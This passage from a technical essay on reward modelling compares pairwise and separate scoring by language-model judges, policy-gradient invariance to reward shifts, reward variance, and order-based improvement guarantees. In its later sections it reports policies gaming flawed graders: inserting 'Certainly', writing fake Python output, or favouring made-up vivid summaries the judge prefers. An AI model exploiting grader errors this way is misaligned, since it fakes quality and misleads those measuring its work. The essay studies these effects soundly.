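| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Rating did better on every adversarial row, and comparing did better on every ordinary one. On the adversarial pairs, comparing trailed rating by 16 points with the weakest judge and by 2 with the strongest. These judges are old models, and the trend suggests that current ones would lose less by comparing, though a stronger policy may also write more convincing bad answers. Rating's poor results on ordinary pairs may be partly due to how the answers were scored. Jeong and colleagues used the judges' raw scores on those pairs, so two answers with the same score counted as a tie. On the adversarial pairs, they averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which separates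 answers more finely.

Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations in which a judge reached the wrong verdict and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. This led them to develop PREPAIR, in which the judge first analyses each answer in a separate call and then compares the two using both analyses. On adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, level with rating. Accuracy reached only 68.7% when the judge wrote the same individual analyses with both answers in view, which suggests that the presence of the rival answer causes the problem. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 3 points compared with plain comparison.

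A judge can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons, because a choice between two answers is easy to guess. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the critiques that language models wrote before choosing between two answers. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning. The researchers assessed each critique by how well it matched the main points of a human one, so a sound objection that the human didn't make would also have counted against it. Even so, rewarding a judge for correct verdicts during training will also reward some bad critiques.

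### Scores that bunch together

Separate scoring typically fails by giving too many answers the same score. In *AffectOmni*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos, with a language model judging its reasoning. When the judge scored each answer alone from 1 to 10, more than 73% of the scores fell between 9 and 10. Within a group of answers to the same question, the standard deviation of the scores was about 5% of the mean. Showing the judge the whole group and asking it to compare the answers before scoring them raised this to about 14%.

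A wider spread of scores is useful only if it reflects real differences, and a judge told to produce a differentiated ranking will do so even when the answers don't differ. The model trained with comparative scoring answered 71.9% of questions correctly, against 69.8% without it. But these figures match those of runs that also used different sets of rewards, so the judging method may not be the cause.

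*Think Before You Score* gives clearer evidence on accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B scored images separately, it gave both images in a pair the same score 41% of the time on one image-generation benchmark and 57% on another. With each tie counted as half right, its accuracy was 54.6% and 53.5%. When it compared the images directly, its accuracy was 66.1% and 64.5%. Comparing therefore helped this untrained judge considerably on image generation, although its verdicts on edited images were close to chance.

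Training the model to score closed most of this gap. It first learned from about 48,000 annotated examples to write a checklist for each image, mark the image against it, and then give a score. Training on about 4,000 preference pairs then refined the scores. The share of ties fell to 12% and 21%, and accuracy rose to 68.4% and 63.9%. The researchers first used a Bradley–Terry reward for the pairs, but it keeps rising as the gap between two scores widens, even after the order is right, so the scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. They replaced it with a reward for exceeding a set margin, which left no incentive to widen the gap further.

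### When comparing is easier

The case for comparing is strongest when two answers differ by less than one step of the rating scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating. The five-point scale did not capture those differences, though a finer one might have captured some of them.

When two answers are close in quality, a language-model judge comparing them can invent a difference. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers that followed all the formatting rules equally well, but one answer in each pair had been rewritten in a more attractive style. The correct verdict was a tie, which the judges were allowed to declare. They did so in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, the scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases. A reward model trained on the comparisons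 would learn to reward style.

The kind of task matters as well as the size of the gap. When a judge is checking whether answers meet stated requirements, it can compare each answer with the list, and the rival answer is only a distraction. Overall quality in conversation has no such list, so a second answer gives the judge something to compare the first with. The results on ordinary MT-Bench pairs fit this explanation, but no experiment has yet varied the task while holding the judges, rating scale and quality gap constant. There is also much less evidence about people than about language models. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people choosing between options concentrated on superficial features, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* didn't test for this.

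Adversarial results matter more in reinforcement learning than the share of adversarial cases in ordinary data would suggest, because a policy in training produces more of whatever the judge rewards, which can include an assertive tone. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard and rewrote their answers to sound more confident. The models climbed sharply under direct comparison but moved much less under separate scoring. A judge that does well on ordinary answers at the start of training may therefore do worse later, as the policy learns what the judge rewards.

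*Think Before You Score* scores each image separately when training its image models, for two reasons. Contradictory verdicts on the same pair would give the policy contradictory rewards, and comparing every pair takes more computation. Some runs sampled 24 images for each prompt, which requires 24 separate scores but 276 comparisons to cover every pair, or 552 if each pair is judged in both orders. Comparing each image with only a few others would take less computation, but its reward would then depend on which images it was compared with.

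## Why the policy gradient depends only on differences in reward

The average policy update depends only on the differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 points to all of those rewards would leave the update the same. This is true whether the rewards come from ratings or comparisons. The size of the differences still matters, because a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but barely separates their scores can make training very slow.

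### The gradient for one prompt

Take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Training moves the policy's parameters in the direction that increases J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

A language model has far too many possible answers to compute this sum, so training estimates it from samples. The identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y) turns the sum into an average over answers drawn from the policy:

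∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ].

In the *policy gradient*, the term ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. A reward of 8 produces a step four times as large as a reward of 2 would. But a reward of 2 still moves the policy toward its answer, even if that answer is the worst in the batch.

The formula therefore seems to use the level of the rewards. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so one answer can gain only what the others lose. Suppose we subtract the same number B, a *baseline*, from the reward of every answer. The gradient changes by

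−B Σ ∇π(y) = −B ∇Σ π(y) = −B ∇1 = 0.

The baseline can differ from prompt to prompt, as long as it doesn't depend on which answer the policy sampled. Bradley–Terry training leaves one constant free for each prompt, and these constants cancel in the same way. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage.

A KL penalty doesn't change this. It replaces the reward with r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty depends on the policy's parameters, it adds the term −β Σ ∇π(y) to the gradient, which is also zero. The same formula therefore works with the penalised reward in place of r.

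### A sum over pairs

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, used the policy's mean reward as the baseline. Write a for the answer whose probability is changing and b for any answer that contributes to the mean. The gradient becomes

∇J = Σ_a [ r(a) − Σ_b π(b) r(b) ] ∇π(a).

The probabilities π(b) add up to 1, so r(a) equals Σ_b π(b) r(a), and the two terms in the bracket combine:

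∇J = Σ_a Σ_b π(b) [ r(a) − r(b) ] ∇π(a).

Every pair of answers appears twice in this sum, once in each order. Averaging the two versions gives

∇J = ½ Σ_a Σ_b π(a) π(b) [ r(a) − r(b) ] ∇log[π(a)/π(b)].

For each pair, the last factor is the direction that makes a more likely relative to b. It is scaled by the reward difference multiplied by the probability of drawing those two answers from the policy. The gradient therefore depends on the rewards only through r(a) − r(b), the same quantity that the Bradley–Terry model fits to people's choices. Wu and colleagues note that their method resembles a pairwise policy gradient that Xu and colleagues published in 2020 for ranking problems.

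With many prompts, the gradient is the average of the gradients for each prompt, so it depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. But prompts with larger differences have more influence on the shared parameters.

### Two summaries and 100 extra points

Suppose the policy can write only two summaries of the beach post. It writes the fuller one 25% of the time, for a reward of 2, and the plainer one 75% of the time, for a reward of 1. Its single parameter is the log odds of writing the fuller summary, so ∇log π is 0.75 for the fuller summary and −0.25 for the plainer one. The table gives the update after sampling one summary, before multiplying by the step size.

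| | Rewards 2 and 1 | Rewards 102 and 101 | Either pair, minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update after sampling the fuller summary | +1.50 | +76.50 | +0.56 |
| Update after sampling the plainer summary | −0.25 | −25.25 | +0.06 |
| Average update | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Standard deviation | 0.76 | 44.06 | 0.22 |

Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the average update at 0.1875, which is π(a) π(b) [r(a) − r(b)], or 0.25 × 0.75 × 1. But it makes individual updates much noisier. Three times out of four, the policy samples the plainer summary and takes a large step towards it. Estimating the gradient as precisely as before would take about 3,400 times as many samples. Subtracting the mean reward solves this problem, and sampling either summary then moves the policy towards the fuller one.

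In practice, the mean reward is unknown, so REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. Lambert explains that leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. With two answers, the advantages are r(a) − r(b) and r(b) − r(a). With K answers, each advantage is the average of K − 1 such differences. A constant added to the rewards for a prompt therefore cancels in every batch, not only on average. GRPO also subtracts a group average, but then divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

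### PPO has to learn the constant

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network. This *value function*, V(x), learns to predict the average reward the policy will earn on prompt x. It lets PPO work with one answer per prompt, but it must also be trained and is usually another large language model.

A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels only once the value network has learned to include it in V(x). Suppose the network correctly predicts an average of 1.25 for the two summaries, and then both rewards rise by 100. The advantages jump from 0.75 and −0.25 to 100.75 and 99.75. Until the network learns the new average, PPO raises the probability of whichever summary it samples, with almost equal strength for both. A real language model has many possible answers, so both summaries could become more likely at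 the expense of answers outside the batch.

Wu and colleagues call an algorithm *invariant* if adding a constant to the reward for each prompt doesn't change the policy update it makes from a given batch of answers. They proved that PPO isn't invariant when the value function starts from the same point with and without the added constants. Two reward models that differ only by such constants fit the preference data equally well, but PPO can learn different policies from them.

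How much harm this does depends on how PPO computes the advantage. If the value function makes just one prediction per prompt, any error in it acts as a poor baseline. It adds noise, but the average gradient over fresh samples stays correct. PPO normally gives each token its own advantage, though, using a method called generalised advantage estimation. In Wu and colleagues' proof, an added constant reaches a token's advantage after shrinking by a fixed factor for every token still to come. (The factor is the product of two settings, and is usually 1 or slightly less.)

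If the factor is below 1, the constant has a larger effect on tokens near the end of an answer. A positive constant then favours shorter answers, and a negative one favours longer answers, until the value function has learned the constant. This is a bias, so averaging over more samples wouldn't remove it.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, avoids the problem by sampling two answers to each prompt and using the difference between their penalised rewards, so any constant added to both cancels exactly. It needs no value function. Like PPO, it takes several steps on each batch and limits how far the policy can move from the version that produced the samples.

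Direct Preference Optimization is also invariant to reward shifts, since its original form has no separate reward function. Wu and colleagues also built an online version, in which the policy samples two answers, a and b, and the reward model labels a the winner with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), which depends only on the difference in reward. Each update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, the same direction as in the pairwise policy gradient but with a different weight.

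They compared the three algorithms on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions, using policies with between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. On question answering, P3O earned more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence from the starting policy. With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O's answers beat PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons, and online DPO's answers beat P3O's in 45.4%. They tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for the other algorithms, so tuning didn't favour P3O. But P3O also updates whole answers, while PPO updates individual tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constants.

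### Why the size of the differences matters

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by a factor scales the update by the same factor. If a reward model gives the two summaries 1.001 and 1.000, their order is still right, but the average update falls from 0.1875 to 0.0001875. At the same step size, the policy would need about 1,000 times as many steps to make the same early progress.

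*Reward variance* measures how far a reward model separates the answers that the policy is likely to give. For one prompt, it is the variance of the reward over answers sampled from the policy, which can also be written as a sum over pairs:

Var = ½ Σ_a Σ_b π(a) π(b) [ r(a) − r(b) ]².

These are the same pairs, with the same probabilities, as in the policy gradient. The usual test of a reward model is its *accuracy*, the share of pairs it orders correctly, which ignores the size of the differences in reward.

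Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the rewards of the two summaries differ by 1, the variance is 0.1875 when the policy writes the fuller one 25% of the time and 0.0099 when it does so 1% of the time. A large difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one is therefore of little use if the policy rarely gives the good one.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low reward variance makes training slow. Let Var₀ be the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time the policy needs to gain a fixed amount of expected reward on any prompt is at least

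C × Var₀^(−1/3).

The gain can be in the reward model's score or in the true reward, and the bound holds with or without a KL penalty. C depends on the size of the gain, the strength of the penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. Because this is a lower bound, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

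### Where the cube root comes from

The proof first shows that low variance means a small gradient. Choose a distance c, and separate the answers whose rewards are within c of the average from those that are further away. After subtracting the average as a baseline, the nearby answers have advantages of at most c, so their contribution to the gradient is at most a multiple of c. The distant answers can have larger advantages, but they are rare. Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to Var/c². The whole gradient is therefore at most a multiple of

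c + Var/c².

Setting c to Var^(1/3) makes both terms equal to Var^(1/3).

A gradient that starts small might still grow quickly, so the proof also has to limit how fast the variance can rise. Razin and colleagues show that the variance rises at a rate of at most a multiple of Var^(4/3), so a small initial variance Var₀ stays small for a time proportional to Var₀^(−1/3). The parameters barely move during that time, so the policy's expected reward can't rise much under any reward function.

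This result covers any policy that generates an answer token by token, including a neural network. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The bound would also weaken if the network became much more responsive to its parameters during training. In their experiments, the researchers saw no sign that this made up for low variance.

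### When an inaccurate reward model teaches faster

Two further theorems compare reward models directly. They also assume exact gradients, and they require a *tabular* policy, which has a separate parameter for every answer to every prompt. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. For tabular policies, the minimum time grows faster as variance falls, in proportion to Var₀^(−1/2).

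Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. By moving the scores closer together, they can make the policy take arbitrarily long to gain a fixed amount of true reward. They then construct a reward model that gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others much lower scores, in the wrong order. When there are many answers, this model ranks almost every pair incorrectly, but the policy quickly learns to give the good answer. This takes time at most proportional to 1/π₀, where π₀ is the good answer's initial probability, provided the KL penalty is weak enough.

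Razin and colleagues prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy harms training. The inaccurate model in their example still gives the best answer its highest score. A model that scored a bad answer highest could move the policy toward that answer just as fast.

Their last theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that gives the first answer fairly often and the second almost never will learn quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that gives the second answer fairly often and the first almost never.

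None of this applies when a reward model only picks the best of several samples. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that task.

### Testing reward variance on language models

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas with Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human judges to provide the "true" reward. They trained reward models on about 33,000 prompts and the policy on about 8,300.

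They trained five reward models with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself; the rest came from UltraFeedback's existing answers. They then made a sixth reward model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This model ranks every pair correctly, but on those prompts it gives different answers nearly equal rewards.

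| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

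To make the variances comparable, the researchers rescaled every reward model to have a variance of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The variance of the true reward within a prompt averaged only 0.256, so about three quarters of its overall variance was between prompts, and the policy gradient can't use that part.

In one experiment, the policy was trained using RLOO with two answers per prompt, so each advantage was the difference between two rewards, apart from the KL penalty. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with a reward model that ranked answers perfectly but had low reward variance than with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

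This advantage disappeared with longer training on a learned reward model, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the model's errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given level of true reward while moving less from the starting policy. High reward variance mainly helps when training is short, and in practice developers often stop after a few epochs.

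Razin and colleagues also measured how well variance and accuracy predicted progress after one epoch, which in their setup covers half of the prompts. Variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training. That correlation is high partly because a reward model whose scores vary more within each prompt has more room for its score to rise. The rise in true reward is a better test, and the next table gives its correlation with variance, with accuracy (averaged over both kinds of answers), and with the average of the two.

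| Setup | Variance | Accuracy | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards rescaled by their spread within prompts | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as the true reward | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |

Variance alone predicted the gain in true reward well only for the larger policy. Variance and accuracy together predicted it much better in four of the five setups. In the fifth, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, so differences in variance could explain little. Each correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but uninformative, so the exact values are uncertain.

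### Different reward models for different policies

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The table gives the rise in true reward for three of the policies, with each reward model's score on the RewardBench accuracy test in brackets.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
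| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy improved most with a different reward model, and the model with the highest RewardBench score was best for only one of them. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three policies, and the scores it gave rose the most in every case. But much of that rise didn't carry over to the true reward, because RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate on the policies' answers.

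Some of the differences are small. For Pythia-1B, the gap between the top two reward models was within the variation between runs. The choice of reward model hardly mattered for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions, where all four gave gains between 0.091 and 0.099.

Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise their variance a hundredfold, but it wouldn't make the reward model better at separating answers. When variance is low, sampling noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change the trends. They suggest sampling more answers per prompt to reduce the noise, or training the reward model to leave larger gaps between better and worse answers.

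## When the order of answers is enough to improve the policy

An order-consistent reward model, as Sun and colleagues define it, is enough to pick the best of several answers. A policy update, however, shifts probability among all the answers at once. The order of the answers can still be enough to guarantee an improvement, depending on the form of the update and on whether the policy can treat each prompt separately.

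### The exponential update

Suppose each update replaces the policy π with

π'(y) = π(y) exp(ηA(y)) / Z,

where A(y) is the advantage of answer y, η is a positive step size, and Z is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's advantage is 1 point higher than another's, its probability grows by a factor of e^η relative to the other's, however common or rare the two answers are.

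*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the *natural policy gradient* takes exactly this form when the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. This method measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the parameters. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that subtracting a prompt's mean reward also leaves this update unchanged. Language models can only approximate this update. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) points out that computing Z is infeasible with so many possible answers.

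Let r be the true reward, which the update never uses. For a small step, π'(y) is approximately π(y)[1 + η(A(y) − Ā)], where Ā is the average advantage. The expected true reward therefore changes by about

η Σ π(y) r(y) [A(y) − Ā] = η Cov(r, A),

the step size times the covariance of the true reward and the advantage under the current policy. The covariance can also be written as a sum over pairs of answers:

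Cov(r, A) = ½ Σ_a Σ_b π(a) π(b) [r(a) − r(b)] [A(a) − A(b)].

If A never decreases as r increases, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so no pair can make the sum smaller. The covariance therefore can't be negative, whatever the sizes of the gaps in A. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a lemma. The covariance is positive if the policy gives some probability to two answers that differ in both r and A.

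The result holds for steps of any size. The exact change is Cov(r, e^(ηA)) / Z, a form that *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) derives for a closely related update. Since e^(ηA) rises with A, the same argument applies.

The three summaries of the beach post have true rewards of 2, 7 and 8. Advantages of −1, 0 and 1 reflect only the order of the rewards. If the policy writes the summaries 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the covariance between advantage and reward is 2.01, and a step with η = 0.1 raises the expected reward from 4.70 to 4.90. The same step raises the average of the squared rewards, or of any other increasing transformation of the rewards, because the argument doesn't depend on the particular values of r.

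Biologists have long used the same covariance to study natural selection. Under the Price equation, described in *The Price equation program* (2018), the average value of a trait changes by its covariance with fitness, provided that individuals pass the trait on unchanged. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to traits of a model's answers. The true reward is one such trait, and training on A raises it only to the extent that it covaries with A. Length or flattery will also rise if answers with high advantages tend to be long or flattering.

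Order alone guarantees that a small step improves the policy, but not by how much. For a given spread of advantages, which roughly determines how far a small step moves the policy in KL divergence, the gain is proportional to the correlation between A and r. It is largest when the gaps in A are proportional to the gaps in r. For the three summaries, the correlation is 0.95, so using only the order loses about 5% of the possible gain. The loss is much greater when one answer stands out. If one of 100 equally likely answers is far better than the other 99, which are nearly equal, evenly spaced ranks achieve only about 17% of the possible gain.

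### Win rates and judging errors

An answer's win rate against the policy's own answers, counting ties as half a win, can serve as its advantage if the judge is always right. A better answer then beats every answer that a worse one beats, so the win rate never falls as the true reward rises. The three summaries have win rates of 25%, 65% and 90%.

Using the win rate W as the advantage also shows what judging errors do. The average win rate is always one half, which simplifies the covariance to

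Cov(r, W) = ½ Σ_a Σ_b π(a) π(b) [r(a) − r(b)] [P(a beats b) − ½].

Suppose the judge makes random errors at a constant rate e on every pair of unequal answers. The last bracket then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. An error rate of 20% leaves 60% of the gain, a rate of 50% leaves none, and a higher rate turns the gain into a loss. With exact win rates, such errors amount to multiplying the step size by 1 − 2e. In practice, training estimates win rates from a limited number of comparisons, so errors also add noise.

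The error rate can vary from pair to pair, and the formula has no negative terms as long as the rate stays below one half on every pair. Xing's example of uneven attention meets this condition, since the majority is right about every pair, even though the second-best answer collects the most wins. The guarantee covers only small steps here, because the win rates are in the wrong order and a large step would move most of the probability to the second-best answer.

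Systematic errors, where the judge is usually wrong about a particular kind of answer, can reverse the gain even if they are uncommon. Suppose the policy writes two honest summaries, worth 9 and 8, each 47.5% of the time. The other 5% of the time it writes a vivid summary full of made-up details, worth 0. The judge ranks the honest summaries correctly but always prefers the made-up one. When two sampled summaries differ, this judge is right 83% of the time, yet the covariance is −0.09, because the judge is right about summaries 1 point apart and wrong about summaries 8 or 9 points apart. Random errors at the same rate would have left the covariance at +0.21. Each update also makes the made-up summary more common, so the judge's accuracy falls during training.

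The experimental evidence comes from graders that mark single answers right or wrong, but the same covariance applies. If a fraction p of the policy's answers are wrong, the covariance between an answer's correctness and its grade is

p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same condition for GRPO. In their model, random errors only slow learning while TPR − FPR is positive, and the policy still ends up answering correctly. When the difference is negative, the policy gets worse until all its answers are wrong. They tested this by adding artificial errors to the grading of Python programs written by a 3-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on new problems switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

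These results assume that error rates don't depend on the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they do. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, using a grader that made errors of a chosen kind.

| Grader's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower progress, similar final level |
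| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

The last two graders have the same kind of flaw, but they led to different behaviour. With the "Certainly" grader, the model put the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly. With the "python" grader, it wrote Python-like code and made up the output. Accuracy could collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training. In another test, a grader that accepted near misses symmetrically around the right answer caused only a plateau, while a lopsided version that accepted fewer wrong answers caused a collapse. A grader's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how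 training will end. The outcome depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger those errors and whether doing so makes its answers worse.

### How the ordinary gradient can fail

The ordinary policy gradient doesn't give the same guarantee, even with a perfect judge, a single prompt and a separate parameter for every answer. In this setting, the policy turns a score for each answer into probabilities using the softmax function, and the gradient changes each score by π(y)[A(y) − Ā]. The extra factor of π(y) means that common answers' scores move more than rare ones'. To first order, the expected true reward changes by the step size times

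Σ π(y)² [r(y) − r̄] [A(y) − Ā],

where r̄ is the average reward. Because of the squared probabilities, this is no longer a covariance, and it can be negative when A and r have the same order. The table gives an example, with changes per unit of step size.

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Change in expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| True reward r | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | |
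| Advantage A | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | |
| Change in probability, exponential update | −0.018 | −0.064 | +0.082 | +0.024 |
| Change in probability, ordinary gradient | +0.003 | −0.015 | +0.013 | −0.0011 |

The middle answer is nearly as good as the best, but its advantage of 0.1 is below the average of 0.18, so both updates make it less likely. The exponential update also makes the worst answer less likely, so all the lost probability goes to the best one. Under the ordinary gradient, the middle answer's score falls more than the worst answer's because the middle answer is eight times as common. Some of its probability therefore goes to the worst answer, and the resulting loss is larger than the gain from making the best answer more likely.

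If A equalled r, every term in the sum would be a square and the true reward couldn't fall. The ordinary gradient therefore needs information about the size of the differences in reward. Even with win rates from a perfect judge, it can lower the true reward. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 3%, 67% and 30% and rewards of 0, 0.995 and 1, the true reward falls, though by only about 0.0002 per unit of step size.

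The loss in the table is temporary. Mei and colleagues note that the ordinary gradient with a separate parameter for every answer eventually reaches the answer with the highest reward. In the table, the answer with the highest true reward also has the highest advantage, so training on A would still find it.

When answers share parameters, training can miss the best answer even if the rewards are correct. Mei and colleagues built small problems with four answers worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 and a policy with only two parameters, which they trained on the true rewards. In one problem, the ordinary gradient settled on the answer worth 8, while the natural gradient found the one worth 9. In another, the results were reversed. They prove that, under a further condition on the features, the ordinary gradient finds the best answer if some setting of the parameters can score the answers in the right order.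 For the natural gradient, the closest fit to the rewards that the parameters can produce must put the best answer first.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Sharing parameters between prompts causes a more basic problem, because the order of the answers doesn't show which prompt matters more. Suppose a single parameter makes the policy double-check its work equally often on three prompts. Double-checking gains 10 points on the first prompt by catching a serious mistake, but loses 1 point on each of the other two, where it only makes the answer longer.

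Training on the differences gives a total of 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so double-checking becomes more common. Training on the order alone weights each prompt equally, so the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and double-checking becomes less common. If the policy goes from double-checking half the time to never, its expected total score over the three prompts falls by 4 points, even though every judgement was correct. No update based only on the order can fix this, because a set of prompts with gaps of +1, −10 and −10 would give the same judgements, and there the policy should stop double-checking.

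If the policy could tell the prompts apart, both kinds of training would teach it to double-check only on the first. So with a suitable update, the order of answers is enough to improve the policy on a single prompt, or on many prompts that it can treat separately. It isn't enough when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue that language models can't avoid such trade-offs because they have far fewer strategies than there are possible prompts. They compare prompts to voters who elect a strategy. In the following version of their example, with numbers added, a policy must use the same strategy on all three prompts.

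| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total value but isn't the best on any one prompt. Strategy A beats the most rivals, so it wins under the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF amounts to this rule when the model can't distinguish the prompts.

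A theorem also sets a general limit. For any pretrained model with m strategies, and any method that learns only from the order of answers, there is some goal for which the best achievable policy is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The limit describes the worst case, so it doesn't establish how much a typical training run loses.

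Noisy comparisons can help if the noise reveals the size of the differences, as it does in the usual Bradley–Terry model. But Zhao and colleagues show that the limit remains in another version of the model, where the odds of choosing one answer over another equal the ratio of their values. Two answers worth 1 and 2 then have the same odds as two worth 10 and 20, so the choices can't show which prompt has more at stake. A small number of ratings would be enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

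The researchers suggest that this explains why preference training barely improves reasoning. Backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider an earlier step, is often unnecessary on a given problem but useful across many. The researchers took 50 questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. A judge can therefore penalise backtracking, but the researchers didn't train a policy on these choices to measure the effect on accuracy.

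### Evolution strategies and dueling bandits

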